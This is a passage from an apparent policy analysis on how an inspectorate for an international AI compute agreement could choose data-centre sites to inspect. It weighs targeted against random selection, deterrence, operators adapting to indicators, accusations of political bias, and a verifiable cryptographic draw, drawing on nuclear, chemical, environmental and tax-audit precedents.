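The inspectorate could not learn the 60% in the same way, because that figure includes violators it has not yet found. If the flag fires for only 20% of violators, 50 visits to flagged sites would find about 1.9 violations instead of 5.4, which is still nearly four times as many as random choice would find. If it fires for only 5% of violators, it is no better than chance, and the inspectorate might need years to find that out.

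Staged tests could provide an early estimate of how the indicators respond to cheating. An operator could volunteer a site and install several hundred accelerators without declaring them, and the inspectorate could then check which of its indicators changed. However, a cooperative company may not simulate cheating the way a real violator would do it.

The inspectorate could also learn from more common events, such as errors in declarations. If these are as common as they are at chemical plants, it might collect enough examples to train a score within a year or two. But that score would mostly predict which operators are careless with paperwork.

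For the first several years, experts would have to set most of the weights by judgement. That favours a short points table with few indicators, since every additional weight is another guess that the inspectorate can't yet check. The inspectorate should also keep the evidence and score for every site, including those it did not visit, as they stood on the day of selection, so that it can later test a revised score against these records.

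## Targeted and random selection when operators adapt

A short points table is easy for governments to check but also easy for operators to learn. Violators who know which facts raise a site's score have a reason to change those facts. An inspectorate could avoid this problem by choosing sites at random instead of by score.

A plain lottery has no criteria for operators to learn. It treats every site equally, so a visit implies no suspicion. Its results also give an unbiased estimate of compliance, though a rough one with only 50 visits. The case for targeting is that each visit finds more violations. In the example of 1,000 sites with 10 violators, 50 visits to flagged sites found about 5.4 violations a year, compared with 0.5 for 50 random visits.

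### When violators stop triggering the flag

That comparison assumed that 60% of violators trigger the flag. Suppose violators learn to avoid it while compliant operators carry on as before, so that 5% of compliant sites still trigger it. The expected number of violations found in a year then changes as follows:

| Share of violators that trigger the flag | 50 flagged visits | 40 flagged and 10 random | 50 random visits |
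|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.4 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| None | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Targeting can remain useful even when many violators learn to avoid the flag. Flagged visits find more violators than random visits do as long as more than 5% of violators trigger the flag, since 5% is the rate among compliant sites. Below that, targeting does worse than random selection because it steers inspectors away from violators.

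Adding a few random visits is poor insurance against the flag failing if the only aim is to find violations. The 40/10 split finds about one fewer violation a year while the flag works, and 0.1 more a year if the flag fails completely.

The inspectorate might also not notice that the flag had failed. Suppose flagged visits used to find five violations a year and now find one. Nine of the ten violators may have learned to avoid the flag, or inspections may have deterred most of them, leaving about two. Flagged visits would produce the same results in both cases. Random visits could distinguish the two cases, but slowly. Ten a year would find about one violation per decade in the first case and probably none in the second. Cheaper random checks, such as comparing a site's delivery records with its declaration, could cover many more sites each year.

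### How likely a visit must be to deter a violation

Random visits are easier to justify as a deterrent. An operator that weighs costs against benefits will comply if:

chance of inspection × penalty > gain from violating

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) models street vendors in Chile as selling banned fish openly when the expected fine is smaller than the profit.

Suppose an AI operator would lose 50 units if inspectors caught it, and would gain 1 unit from a violation at a small site or 10 at a large one. To deter violations, the chance of inspection must be above 1/50, or 2%, at small sites and above 10/50, or 20%, at large ones. If 900 of the 1,000 sites are small and 100 are large, this takes about 18 visits to small sites and 20 to large ones, or 38 of the 50 visits available.

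A plain lottery would give every site a 5% chance of inspection, which is more than is needed to deter violations at small sites but only a quarter of what is needed at large ones. Sending all 50 visits to large sites would give each of them a 50% chance, but small sites could then violate the agreement with no risk of inspection. A score should therefore give a higher chance to sites where the operator would gain more from a violation, without reducing any site's chance to zero. The OPCW sought a similar balance with its 85/10/5 split.

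An operator that has learned to avoid every indicator faces only the random floor, so the floor has to be high enough to deter it on its own. In the example, a floor that high leaves 12 visits for flagged sites. If nobody were deterred and violators were equally common at small and large sites, this plan would find about 1.7 violations a year instead of 5.4. If the floor did deter operators, there would be few violations to find. The hit rate would fall in both cases, so funders who judged the inspectorate by its hit rate would push it to abandon the floor.

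Several complications make deterrence harder than the formula suggests:

- Inspectors may not recognise the violation. If they would recognise a disguised training run only 20% of the time, a large site would need a visit every year to be deterred.
- The violation may be short. A site with a 20% chance of inspection in a year has only about a 5% chance during a three-month training run. Records that survive the run would let a later visit count too.
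- The gain may exceed the penalty. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from a secret training run might accept any penalty the agreement could impose, and no selection rule would deter it.

The inspectorate may also have too few visits for a useful floor. With 20 visits a year, it could inspect the 100 large sites at the 20% rate they need, or all 1,000 sites at 2%, but not both. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model gives a similar result: when inspectors have enough capacity, spreading visits evenly between two markets works best in the long run. When they don't, an even spread deters nobody, and it's better to concentrate on one market and give up on the other.

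Nobody knows the real gains and penalties for violating an AI agreement, but the formula is still useful for checking whether a proposed floor is plausible. For a 1% floor to deter a violation, the penalty must be more than 100 times the gain, even if inspectors never miss anything.

### Extra random inspections in Gujarat

The best field evidence against relying on random visits comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random but still chose its usual visits itself.

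The factories that received twice as many inspections complied only slightly more. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting, because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose. When the regulator decided where to inspect, half the factories received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten.

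Duflo and colleagues then used the experiment to fit a model of how the regulator chose factories and how the factories responded. In their simulations, the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution. The researchers estimate that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

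The deterrence condition suggests another possible reason why doubling the visits did so little. Extra visits deter an operator only if they raise its chance of inspection enough that a violation is no longer worthwhile. In the AI example, raising a large site's chance of inspection from 5% to 10% would change nothing, because deterring its operator requires a 20% chance.

The result should apply only partly to AI. Pollution is common, and a regulator that has visited factories for years has a good idea of which ones are dirty. A new AI inspectorate would have no such experience, and violations would probably be much rarer. The Gujarat regulator also relied on its own judgement instead of a published formula. The study therefore provides good evidence that targeting can work better than random selection, but not that it would still work after operators had learned the rule.

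### Visits that operators can predict

Operators can also adapt to the timing of inspections. To save money, many US monitoring sites measure airborne particles on only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes each year's dates in advance. The agency chose a fixed cycle because a random schedule would have cost more.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap was over 7% when a county's pollution had exceeded the annual limit in the previous month, and undetectable when it had been far below the limit. Polluters, or the officials responsible for them, seem to have adapted mainly when a county was at risk of penalties.

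The gap is unlikely to be a coincidence. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day. He also found a gap of about 2.1% near 490 monitoring sites while they operated. It disappeared after they shut down, although the national monitoring calendar continued.

Local governments may have helped to coordinate the response. On monitored days, they were about 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which urges people to drive less and save energy. Zou estimates that monitoring influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the warnings can't be the whole explanation. Such coordination is still relevant to AI, because a host government that knew the inspection dates could warn every operator in the country.

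More frequent measurement reduced the gap. At sites that measured every third day, it was below 0.3% and may have been due to chance. Measuring daily cost about $41,000 per site a year, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day, so the agency could have had six times as many measurements for about twice the price. An AI inspectorate might do better to spend money on continuous electricity metering than on more visits, at least for violations that change a site's power use.

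But operators can interfere with a meter too. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether US air monitors tended to go offline on days when local governments had forecast bad air. They examined more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with this suspicious pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City collected 33% fewer samples on alert days. Meters also fail for innocent reasons, but an inspectorate should raise a site's priority if its readings tend to go missing when other evidence suggests unusual activity.

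The Chilean study tested predictable visits directly. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it breeds. In September 2015, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomly assigned 83 of 106 groups of market vendors to receive visits from the national fisheries service. Inspectors visited some groups on a fixed schedule and others on days that changed from week to week. A vendor caught selling hake faced a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. To measure the effect on actual sales, the researchers sent people posing as customers to try to buy hake.

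Unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with markets that inspectors did not visit. Predictable visits reduced it by 6 points, an effect that may have been due to chance. The difference between the two schedules was statistically significant. Unpredictable visits were harder for the fisheries service to organise because inspectors had to be available for longer periods.

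Vendors also learned what inspectors looked for. Some hid the hake, and others put it on ice and told inspectors they had bought it before the ban, which inspectors tended to accept. Visits reduced open sales of fresh hake by 18 points but all hake sales by only 13, and the 13-point drop was not statistically significant. Measuring only what inspectors could see would have overstated the effect.

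More frequent visits seemed to work less well than weekly ones, with a reduction of 7 points rather than 16. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think frequent visits taught vendors the inspectors' weaknesses faster. Their explanation is plausible, but the difference may well be due to chance. Inspectors of AI data centres could make their own weaknesses harder to learn by varying what they examine, for example by counting chips on one visit and checking computing logs on the next.

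The Chilean and Gujarat results are compatible. Targeting helped in Gujarat because the regulator chose factories more worth inspecting. Vendors in Chile couldn't tell when inspectors would come, which is why randomness helped there. An AI inspectorate could get both advantages by using the risk score to set each site's chance of inspection, then drawing the sites and dates at random.

### Chips designed to fit the rule

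Companies can often get around a rule without breaking it. In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to China using limits on performance and on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data with each other. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Nvidia and other designers then legally developed chips below the limits to keep selling to China. Nvidia designed its Chinese versions around the limit on interconnect speed. BIS believed such chips might be nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models.

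A year later, BIS dropped interconnect speed from the rule. To block future workarounds, it added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's performance divided by its area. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the change to cover the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had developed to comply with the first rule.

The new rule required a licence for any data-centre chip with a total processing performance of at least 4,800 units, or at least 1,600 if its density was 5.92 or more. BIS was concerned that buyers would otherwise combine many smaller chips to match a restricted one, according to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*. For the same reason, the limits applied to the combined performance of all the chips on a circuit board. BIS also required companies to notify it before exporting certain chips just below the limits.

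Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20, which Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* as specially designed to meet the US limits. The US government stopped its export in April 2025, then reversed that decision three months later. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite having US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

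The case shows how quickly a capable company can respond to a published number when a large market depends on it, though it isn't evidence of cheating, because these chips were lawful products. If BIS was right, Nvidia could reduce interconnect speed without making the chips much less useful for training. Reducing total performance would have hurt its customers more. This suggests that the most durable indicators are those an operator can change only by giving up most of what it would gain from a violation.

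A sharp threshold makes adaptation more attractive. If an inspectorate visited every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents once a year and gave all smaller sites a 2% chance, an operator just above the line would have a strong reason to shrink slightly. If the chance of inspection instead rose in proportion to capacity, shrinking a site by 1% would lower its chance by only 1%. The inspectorate could arrange this by drawing accelerators at random from the declared total and visiting the sites that held them. Dividing the same accelerators among more buildings would then barely change the chance that inspectors visited at least one of those buildings.

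If an agreement needs a threshold, inspectors can check whether an unusual number of sites declare a capacity just below it. Such a cluster would suggest that operators are adapting to the threshold, but it would not be a sign of violations, since a compliant operator may also want fewer visits.

### Which indicators are hard to change

The same test applies to the indicators discussed in earlier sections:

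| Indicator | Who controls the evidence | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared customers and uses | The operator | Low, because the operator fills in the form |
| Website and office address | The operator | Low |
| Ultimate parent company | The owners, company registries and banks | Moderate, because other records may contradict a new structure |
| Chip deliveries | Sellers, carriers and customs offices | High, because several organisations would have to falsify records |
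| Power supply and cooling | The operator, the utility and the builders | High, because construction is slow and less power means fewer working chips |

Durable indicators can still be imprecise, as power estimates are, or give many false alarms, as gaps in delivery records do.

Indicators that operators can easily change can also be useful, especially in the first year or two. A false customer list puts the operator's claim on record, and an employee or a contract may later contradict it. If the agreement makes a false declaration a violation in itself, inspectors can act on the false list without proving what the chips computed.

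The inspectorate should expect indicators that operators can easily avoid triggering to become less useful over time. In the example, the flag at first multiplies the odds of a violation by 12, but if only 10% of violators still trigger it, the flag only doubles those odds. An inspectorate that kept the old weight would estimate an 11% chance of a violation at each flagged site, when the true chance was 2%. It would then rank those sites above others with stronger evidence of a violation.

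Compliant operators adapt too, which can make an indicator more accurate. If the inspectorate announces that late declarations will raise a site's score, honest companies may start filing on time, while some violators continue to file late because they struggle to make false records consistent. If the share of compliant sites flagged fell from 5% to 1% and 60% of violating sites were still flagged, about 16 sites would be flagged and 6 of them would be in violation, raising the hit rate from 11% to 38%. Announcing an indicator therefore helps when honest operators can change it more easily than violators can, and hurts when the reverse is true.

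### Secret or published criteria

Secrecy would slow adaptation, because an operator that doesn't know what raises its score may change the wrong things or decide not to risk a violation. But operators can infer secret criteria from the sites inspectors visit. A cloud company with 40 data centres can compare the ones inspectors chose with the ones they didn't, while a company with a single site learns very little. Secrecy would therefore protect less against the largest operators, whose violations would matter most.

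Deterrence is a reason to publish at least the odds of a visit. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, vendors estimate these odds from the visits they have seen. Fish vendors can learn this way within a month. A small data centre with a 2% yearly chance would be visited once every 50 years on average, so its operator would have almost no experience to learn from. The operator might assume that inspectors never come, and then the floor would not deter it. If the inspectorate announced the floor and reported its number of visits each year, the operator would have more reason to believe in the floor.

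The field evidence doesn't settle how much to disclose, since the studies in Gujarat, Chile and the United States didn't compare published criteria with secret ones. The OPCW publishes its whole formula, but without known violations it can't test whether that helps anyone evade inspection. The export rules are also a poor guide, because BIS had to publish its chip limits so that companies could obey them. An inspectorate also has to publish what the agreement forbids, but operators can comply without knowing how the inspectorate chooses sites.

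The inspectorate could therefore decide item by item what to publish. It would lose little by publishing that it compares deliveries with declarations and chips with power, because these indicators are hard for operators to alter. It could also publish the floor for each size of site. It has more reason to keep secret the exact weights of indicators that are easy to alter, and the cut-offs for what counts as an unusual change. The draw and the dates should stay secret until inspectors are on their way.

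Even then, operators could learn a good deal about the scoring from the declaration form. If they have to report what share of capacity their largest customer uses, they will guess that it affects their score. The inspectorate could also request information it doesn't score, or change the weights from year to year, but the first adds paperwork and the second makes results harder to compare over time.

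Secret criteria should also only raise a site's chance of inspection above the published floor. Even a violator that guessed every secret weight correctly would then have at least that minimum chance of being inspected.

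## Accusations of political bias and how selection rules answer them

Keeping some weights secret makes evasion harder, but a government whose sites receive many visits then can't check why inspectors chose them. Accusations of bias tend to mix several complaints, which need different evidence and different remedies:

- The criteria are proxies for nationality. A rule that never mentions China can still single out Chinese sites if it counts something more common there.
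- The information comes from rivals. States with large intelligence services supply most tips, and mostly about their adversaries.
- Officials use their discretion unevenly, excusing in one country what they pursue in another.

A government with something to hide can make the same complaints, so an inspectorate needs a way to show whether they are true.

### The dispute over the state-level concept

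The IAEA has faced all of these complaints since 2012, over how closely it inspects each country. It used to work through a common list of inspection activities, the Safeguards Criteria, at each facility. Under the "state-level concept", a term it has used since 2004, it considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole and writes a separate plan for that country. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the current procedure:

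1. Staff identify the plausible ways in which the country could obtain enough material for a nuclear weapon, such as diverting fuel from a declared reactor and processing it in a secret plant.
2. They estimate how long each path would take, and class it as near term (up to two years), medium term (two to five) or long term (five or more).
3. They set higher detection goals for short paths and for paths that involve the most sensitive material, such as highly enriched uranium.
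4. They choose inspections and other checks to meet those goals, and decide how often to make them.

The agency says this analysis involves no judgement about whether a country intends to build a weapon. Like the OPCW's score, the analysis mainly measures capability. But the agency also considers six "state-specific factors": the type of agreement and the agency's past conclusions, the country's nuclear industry, the quality of its nuclear accounting, the inspection methods the agency can use there, the government's cooperation, and the agency's experience in the country. Cooperation includes filing reports on time and issuing visas to inspectors, so a government's behaviour can affect how often inspectors come.

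At a board meeting in June 2012, Russia attacked the plan to extend this approach. In *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (2012), the nuclear policy analyst Mark Hibbs pieced together its objections from interviews, since the Russian government declined to discuss them with him. The IAEA held six technical meetings with member states, then replied in August 2014 in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards*.

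| Objection | The agency's reply |
|---|---|
| It applies double standards: it pursued Iran over unreported nuclear work, but in 2005 made no finding of non-compliance against South Korea for unreported uranium enrichment | It uses the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement |
| The state-specific factors are subjective | The list of six is complete, and it excludes political considerations |
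| Intelligence from other states could shape its findings | Such information is a very small part of the total; staff check it and ask the state concerned first |
| The board should approve the concept, not the agency's staff | The concept uses only powers that existing agreements already grant |

Rules that treat states equally within each type of agreement can still treat states under different types unequally. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including Russia and the United States, have agreements under which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects only facilities it selects from a list each state offers. An AI agreement would create a similar inequality if it set gentler rules for the states that already had the largest data centres.

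The amount of outside information is also a poor measure of its influence. Each year the agency receives about 700,000 entries in states' nuclear accounts and only about 150 reports of refused attempts to buy nuclear goods, but one credible tip can affect where inspectors go more than thousands of routine entries. The agency's better argument is that it has rejected some outside information as not credible.

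Most of the people Hibbs asked thought Russia's real concern was political. Russia feared that findings based on Western intelligence could be used to justify US military action, especially after the agency's November 2011 report on Iran. Some Western experts agreed in principle with Russia about South Korea, though many thought South Korea's violations were minor compared with Iran's record of deception. The South Korean case also had little to do with the state-level concept.

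Other governments had doubts too, and some asked whether the agency's deep investigation of Iran was a trial run for routine inspections elsewhere, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014). Brazil proposed additions to that year's safeguards resolution during negotiations among member states, according to the IAEA (2014). The nuclear lawyer Laura Rockwood called the response to the agency's first report on the concept "decidedly vitriolic" and objected that some states were using the debate to attack measures dating from the early 1990s.

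The agency went ahead anyway, and by the end of 2019 it had written plans for 132 states. *IAEA Safeguards System*, by a Russian and an American expert, Bytchkov and Cooley, found that important concerns remained. The plans were internal documents that even the inspected state could not see, and nobody outside the agency had assessed them. The results also depended on each team's judgement of how quickly a country could develop a technology it lacked.

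The agency has since tried to reduce the role of judgement. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, Brazil and the United States, helped it define a model secret plant, with a standard time for processing roughly enough material for a bomb, and the equipment, knowledge and industry a country would need to build and run one. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the revised procedure to 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of inspections and other field visits stayed the same or fell. This is some evidence that tailoring did not become a pretext for heavier inspections. But all 45 had already accepted the Additional Protocol and received the agency's conclusion that their nuclear material was in peaceful use. The agency has not yet applied the procedure to states without that conclusion, where accusations of bias are more likely.

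Russia helped to set the standards but still withheld its consent. At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, its delegate, Mikhail Kondratenkov, said the tailored plans were "merely an experiment" until the board receives a full report and decides on it (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). He also wanted the agency to rely only on information it is prepared to defend in open debate. That rule would exclude most secret intelligence, even as a reason to take a closer look.

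Kondratenkov began by condemning the US and Israeli bombing of Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA inspection. The bombing makes Russia's old fear harder to dismiss as a pretext, though it does not show that the agency chose its inspections unfairly. After 14 years, Russia still does not accept the concept, which the agency continues to extend.

### Complaints about the chemical lottery

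The OPCW publishes less about who objects to its choice of sites. It attributes the complaint about quick repeat inspections only to "some States Parties", so outsiders can't tell whether developing or industrial states made it. In 2008 and 2010, member states called for more inspections at the sites most relevant to chemical weapons, and the ambassadors of Malaysia and the Netherlands led the talks on how to do this. Under the resulting compromise, which is the current method, the OPCW sorts each state's sites into thirds by score. This changed which sites inspectors would visit within a country, but kept the expected number of visits to each country essentially the same. States could therefore agree on better targeting without reopening the question of which countries would be inspected most.

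The results still give some governments grounds for complaint. In the OPCW's 2022 plan, Latin America and the Caribbean had 5% of the sites and 8% of the inspections. A site there was nearly twice as likely to be inspected as one in Asia, which had a smaller share of the inspections than of the sites. The group of Western European and allied states had 31% of the sites and 32% of the inspections. The formula can produce this result without any suspicion of Latin America, because it favours states with few sites.

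Chance adds to the differences in how many inspections states receive. States that declared between 105 and 160 sites were due to receive two to nine inspections. A government with nine might well suspect bias, even if the draw was fair.

### Unequal burdens from a rule that ignores race

US tax audits provide the best evidence that a selection rule can burden one group more than another without using the trait that defines the group. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates taxpayers' race from their names and neighbourhoods, because the IRS does not record it. The paper uses two formulas to put lower and upper limits on the true difference in audit rates, and checks the assumptions behind these limits against North Carolina voter records, in which people report their own race.

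Among 148 million tax returns for 2014, Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. Among claimants, Black taxpayers were still audited at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others, so differences in how often each group claimed the credit do not fully explain the gap.

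To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used results from nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other selection rules. Each rule audited the same share of claimants, about 1.45%:

| Rule for choosing claimants to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
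| Highest predicted unpaid tax of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest actual unpaid tax of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rules based on actual amounts serve only as benchmarks, because an agency learns those amounts only from an audit. They show that the choice of what to look for reversed the disparity. Overclaimed credits often involve mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim, and these mistakes were more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The largest sums of unpaid tax came from hidden business income, mostly on other taxpayers' returns.

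Prediction errors seem to have widened the gap. The IRS uses birth certificates to check claims, and those for children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lacked information about the father.

The fairer rule would also have found more money. Returns chosen for predicted unpaid tax averaged $10,164 owing, compared with $5,952 for those chosen for predicted overclaims. But auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, so switching would have raised the cost per audit nearly tenfold. The extra tax found would still have far exceeded the extra cost. This comparison is simulated and doesn't estimate how either rule would affect taxpayers' future honesty.

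### What would count as bias for AI sites

An AI inspectorate would face a similar choice of objective. If it tried to find as many violations as possible, it might mostly visit small operators with poor paperwork, many in countries with little experience of filing declarations. If it tried to limit the computing power involved in violations, it would concentrate on the largest sites, which are in only a few countries. Most of the largest sites Epoch AI has catalogued are in the United States, although Epoch also finds American sites more easily.

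Unequal numbers of visits are therefore weak evidence of bias. Suppose state A has 80 large sites and 120 small ones, while state B has 10 large sites and 190 small ones. If every large site has a 20% yearly chance of inspection and every small site 2%, A will receive about 18 visits a year and B about 6, even though sites of the same size have the same chance in both states. Now suppose the inspectorate changes the chance for large sites to 15% in A and 30% in B, and keeps small sites at 2%. A still receives about twice as many visits, 14 compared with 7, but the selection is biased against B because its large sites are twice as likely to be inspected as A's.

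A better test is whether sites with similar capacity, declared uses and unexplained discrepancies have the same chance of selection in every country. The inspectorate should compare these chances rather than visit numbers, which depend partly on luck. If it drew 10 sites at random each year from 100 identical ones, 50 in each of two countries, one country would receive at least seven of the visits in about one year in three.

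The tax study shows why this test isn't enough: an automated rule that ignores race treats identical returns identically, but the burden can still be very unequal. For each factor that is more common in some countries, the inspectorate also needs to ask whether it helps find what the agreement bans, and whether another factor would work equally well with less inequality.

Raising a site's risk score because inspectors couldn't find a building permit would probably be unfair, since it would penalise sites in countries that publish few permits. A refusal to declare peak power would be a fairer factor if the agreement required everyone to declare it.

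### Publishing the factors but not the weights

A published list of selection factors lets states confirm that nationality isn't on it and object to factors that are likely proxies for nationality. The IAEA's list of six factors allowed this, but Bytchkov and Cooley found that it remained unclear how the agency used them for any particular state.

An AI inspectorate could let a small panel of experts from rival states examine the weights in confidence, though a member might leak them. The panel could score pairs of invented sites that differ only in country, then remove one factor at a time to see which countries' scores fall. How much publishing the factors reduces detection depends on how easily operators can change them. In the example of 1,000 sites and 50 visits, if publication cut the share of violators that trigger the flag from 60% to 20%, inspectors would find 1.9 violations a year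 instead of 5.4. The loss should be much smaller for factors that are harder to change, such as chip deliveries or power supply.

### Caps and geographical shares

A cap on visits protects a state from harassment, but also any violators there from inspection. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 sites are in one state, and violators are equally common everywhere. Without a cap, that state would receive about 35 of the 50 visits to flagged sites. With the OPCW's limit of 20, inspectors would run out of flagged sites elsewhere and spend about 13 visits on unflagged ones. They would find about 4.0 violations a year instead of 5.4.

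A cap also weakens deterrence in the states with the most sites. If each large site needed a 20% chance of inspection per year, a state with 150 of them would require 30 visits a year. With a cap of 20 visits, each site's chance would be 13% at most. The cap should therefore rise with a state's declared computing capacity, without a fixed upper limit.

Inspectors can lose fewer detections with geographical shares. If each state receives visits in proportion to its number of sites and inspectors choose the flagged sites within it, they lose almost none as long as violators are evenly spread. But if all ten violators were in a state with 100 of the 1,000 sites, that state would receive only five visits, and inspectors would find about 2.9 violations instead of 5.4. The inspectorate could limit this loss by fixing shares for most visits and choosing sites for the rest on the evidence alone.

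### A draw that every state can check

Even states that accept the formula may suspect that someone tampered with the draw. The OPCW's Director-General runs the selection program, and its published method gives states no way to verify the result. Standard cryptographic tools could provide one:

1. The inspectorate fixes each site's chance of selection and picks a long random number. It publishes a digital fingerprint of both, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them.
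2. Each state picks its own random number and submits a fingerprint of it. Once all the fingerprints are in, the states reveal their numbers.
3. The inspectorate combines all the numbers, including its own, and uses the result to draw the sites. States can't predict the draw because they don't know the inspectorate's number.
4. After the visits, the inspectorate reveals its number, and states repeat the calculation.

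If everyone reveals their number, nobody can steer the draw as long as at least one participant chose theirs at random. The software could also give each site its own fingerprint and draw it separately. A state could then check its own sites without learning other states' scores, although the total number of visits would vary between draws.

This remedy barely reduces detection if the inspectorate keeps its number secret until the visits are over. A leak would reveal every site in the draw, so the inspectorate should make a new draw every month or so instead of one for the whole year. States would also learn their own sites' chances afterwards, which could help operators infer the weights. The calculation proves that the draw followed the chances the inspectorate set, but not that those chances were fair.

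### Reviewing the visits that officials choose

Some visits, such as those prompted by an urgent tip, can't wait for a draw. Banning them would remove much of the value of intelligence and experience, which helped the Gujarat regulator choose factories better than a lottery could. The inspectorate could instead let officials choose a fixed number of visits, perhaps 10 of its 50. The officials would write down their reasons beforehand, and a panel from several regions would review them afterwards.

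The IAEA already sends its plan for each state through several levels of managers and a committee, but all of these reviewers work for the agency. Outside reviewers would be more convincing to a suspicious government. They should also review decisions not to visit a site, because favouritism is as likely to show in those decisions as in the choice of sites to inspect.

Reserving ten visits for officials to choose doesn't reduce the number of violations found if their picks reveal violations at least as often as visits to flagged sites do, about 11% of the time in the example. If their picks are no better than random, the inspectorate misses about one more violation a year. Requiring approval before each visit would do more harm, since each extra person who reads the request could warn the operator, and a delay would give the operator time to move chips.

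### Explaining an anomaly before a visit

When outside information raises a question about a state's declarations, the IAEA always contacts that state first. Giving AI operators the same chance to explain would protect them from visits over late deliveries or confused units. In the earlier example of delivery records, asking for explanations raised the share of visits that found a violator from 2% to 24%, although two of the ten violators avoided a visit through their explanations.

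The larger drawback is that questioning an operator before a visit warns it. Nuclear work can leave traces that inspectors find years later, but an operator can remove accelerators from a building or stop a training run within days. The inspectorate could therefore ask before visiting when it finds gaps in records that the operator can't alter, such as a seller's list of serial numbers, and visit before asking when a tip concerns work in progress. It should also keep a site in the random draw while it waits for an answer. If it routinely questions many compliant operators, a question will be less of a sign that it suspects a particular site.

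### Publishing results by country

The US tax case also shows that outsiders can't judge an agency's promise to correct a bias if they can't see the results. The IRS acknowledged the racial disparity in May 2023. It then audited fewer claimants of the credit and began testing two new selection models. In September 2024, advisers to the U.S. Treasury (2024) could not judge from the available data whether the changes would work. The tax agency's inspector general, TIGTA, reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the IRS still needed to define its process for reducing the disparity and had no results yet.

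An AI inspectorate could publish each country's number of sites, visits and confirmed violations every year. Readers would need to compare hit rates, the share of visits that confirm a violation, with care because they depend on how common violations are. Suppose 5% of sites in one country are in violation and 1% in another, and inspectors visit every flagged site in both. If the flag works equally well in each, the hit rates will be 39% and 11%, even though compliant sites in both countries have the same 5% chance of a visit. A low hit rate may also mean that inspections are deterring violations.

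Hit rates are harder still to compare between countries when each receives few visits. If the true hit rate in a country were 10%, inspectors would have a 12% chance of finding no violations in 20 visits. The inspectorate should therefore combine several years of results. It should also publish the average chance of selection for similar sites in each country, which reveals unequal treatment even when inspectors find no violations.

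Publication doesn't use up visits needed for detection, but it can change which visits the inspectorate makes. A government whose inspections have found no violations for several years will demand fewer of them, and if the inspectorate gives way, it will be less likely to catch a later violation there. The inspectorate could reduce this pressure by agreeing in advance on the minimum level of random inspections and ruling out cuts below it based on past results.
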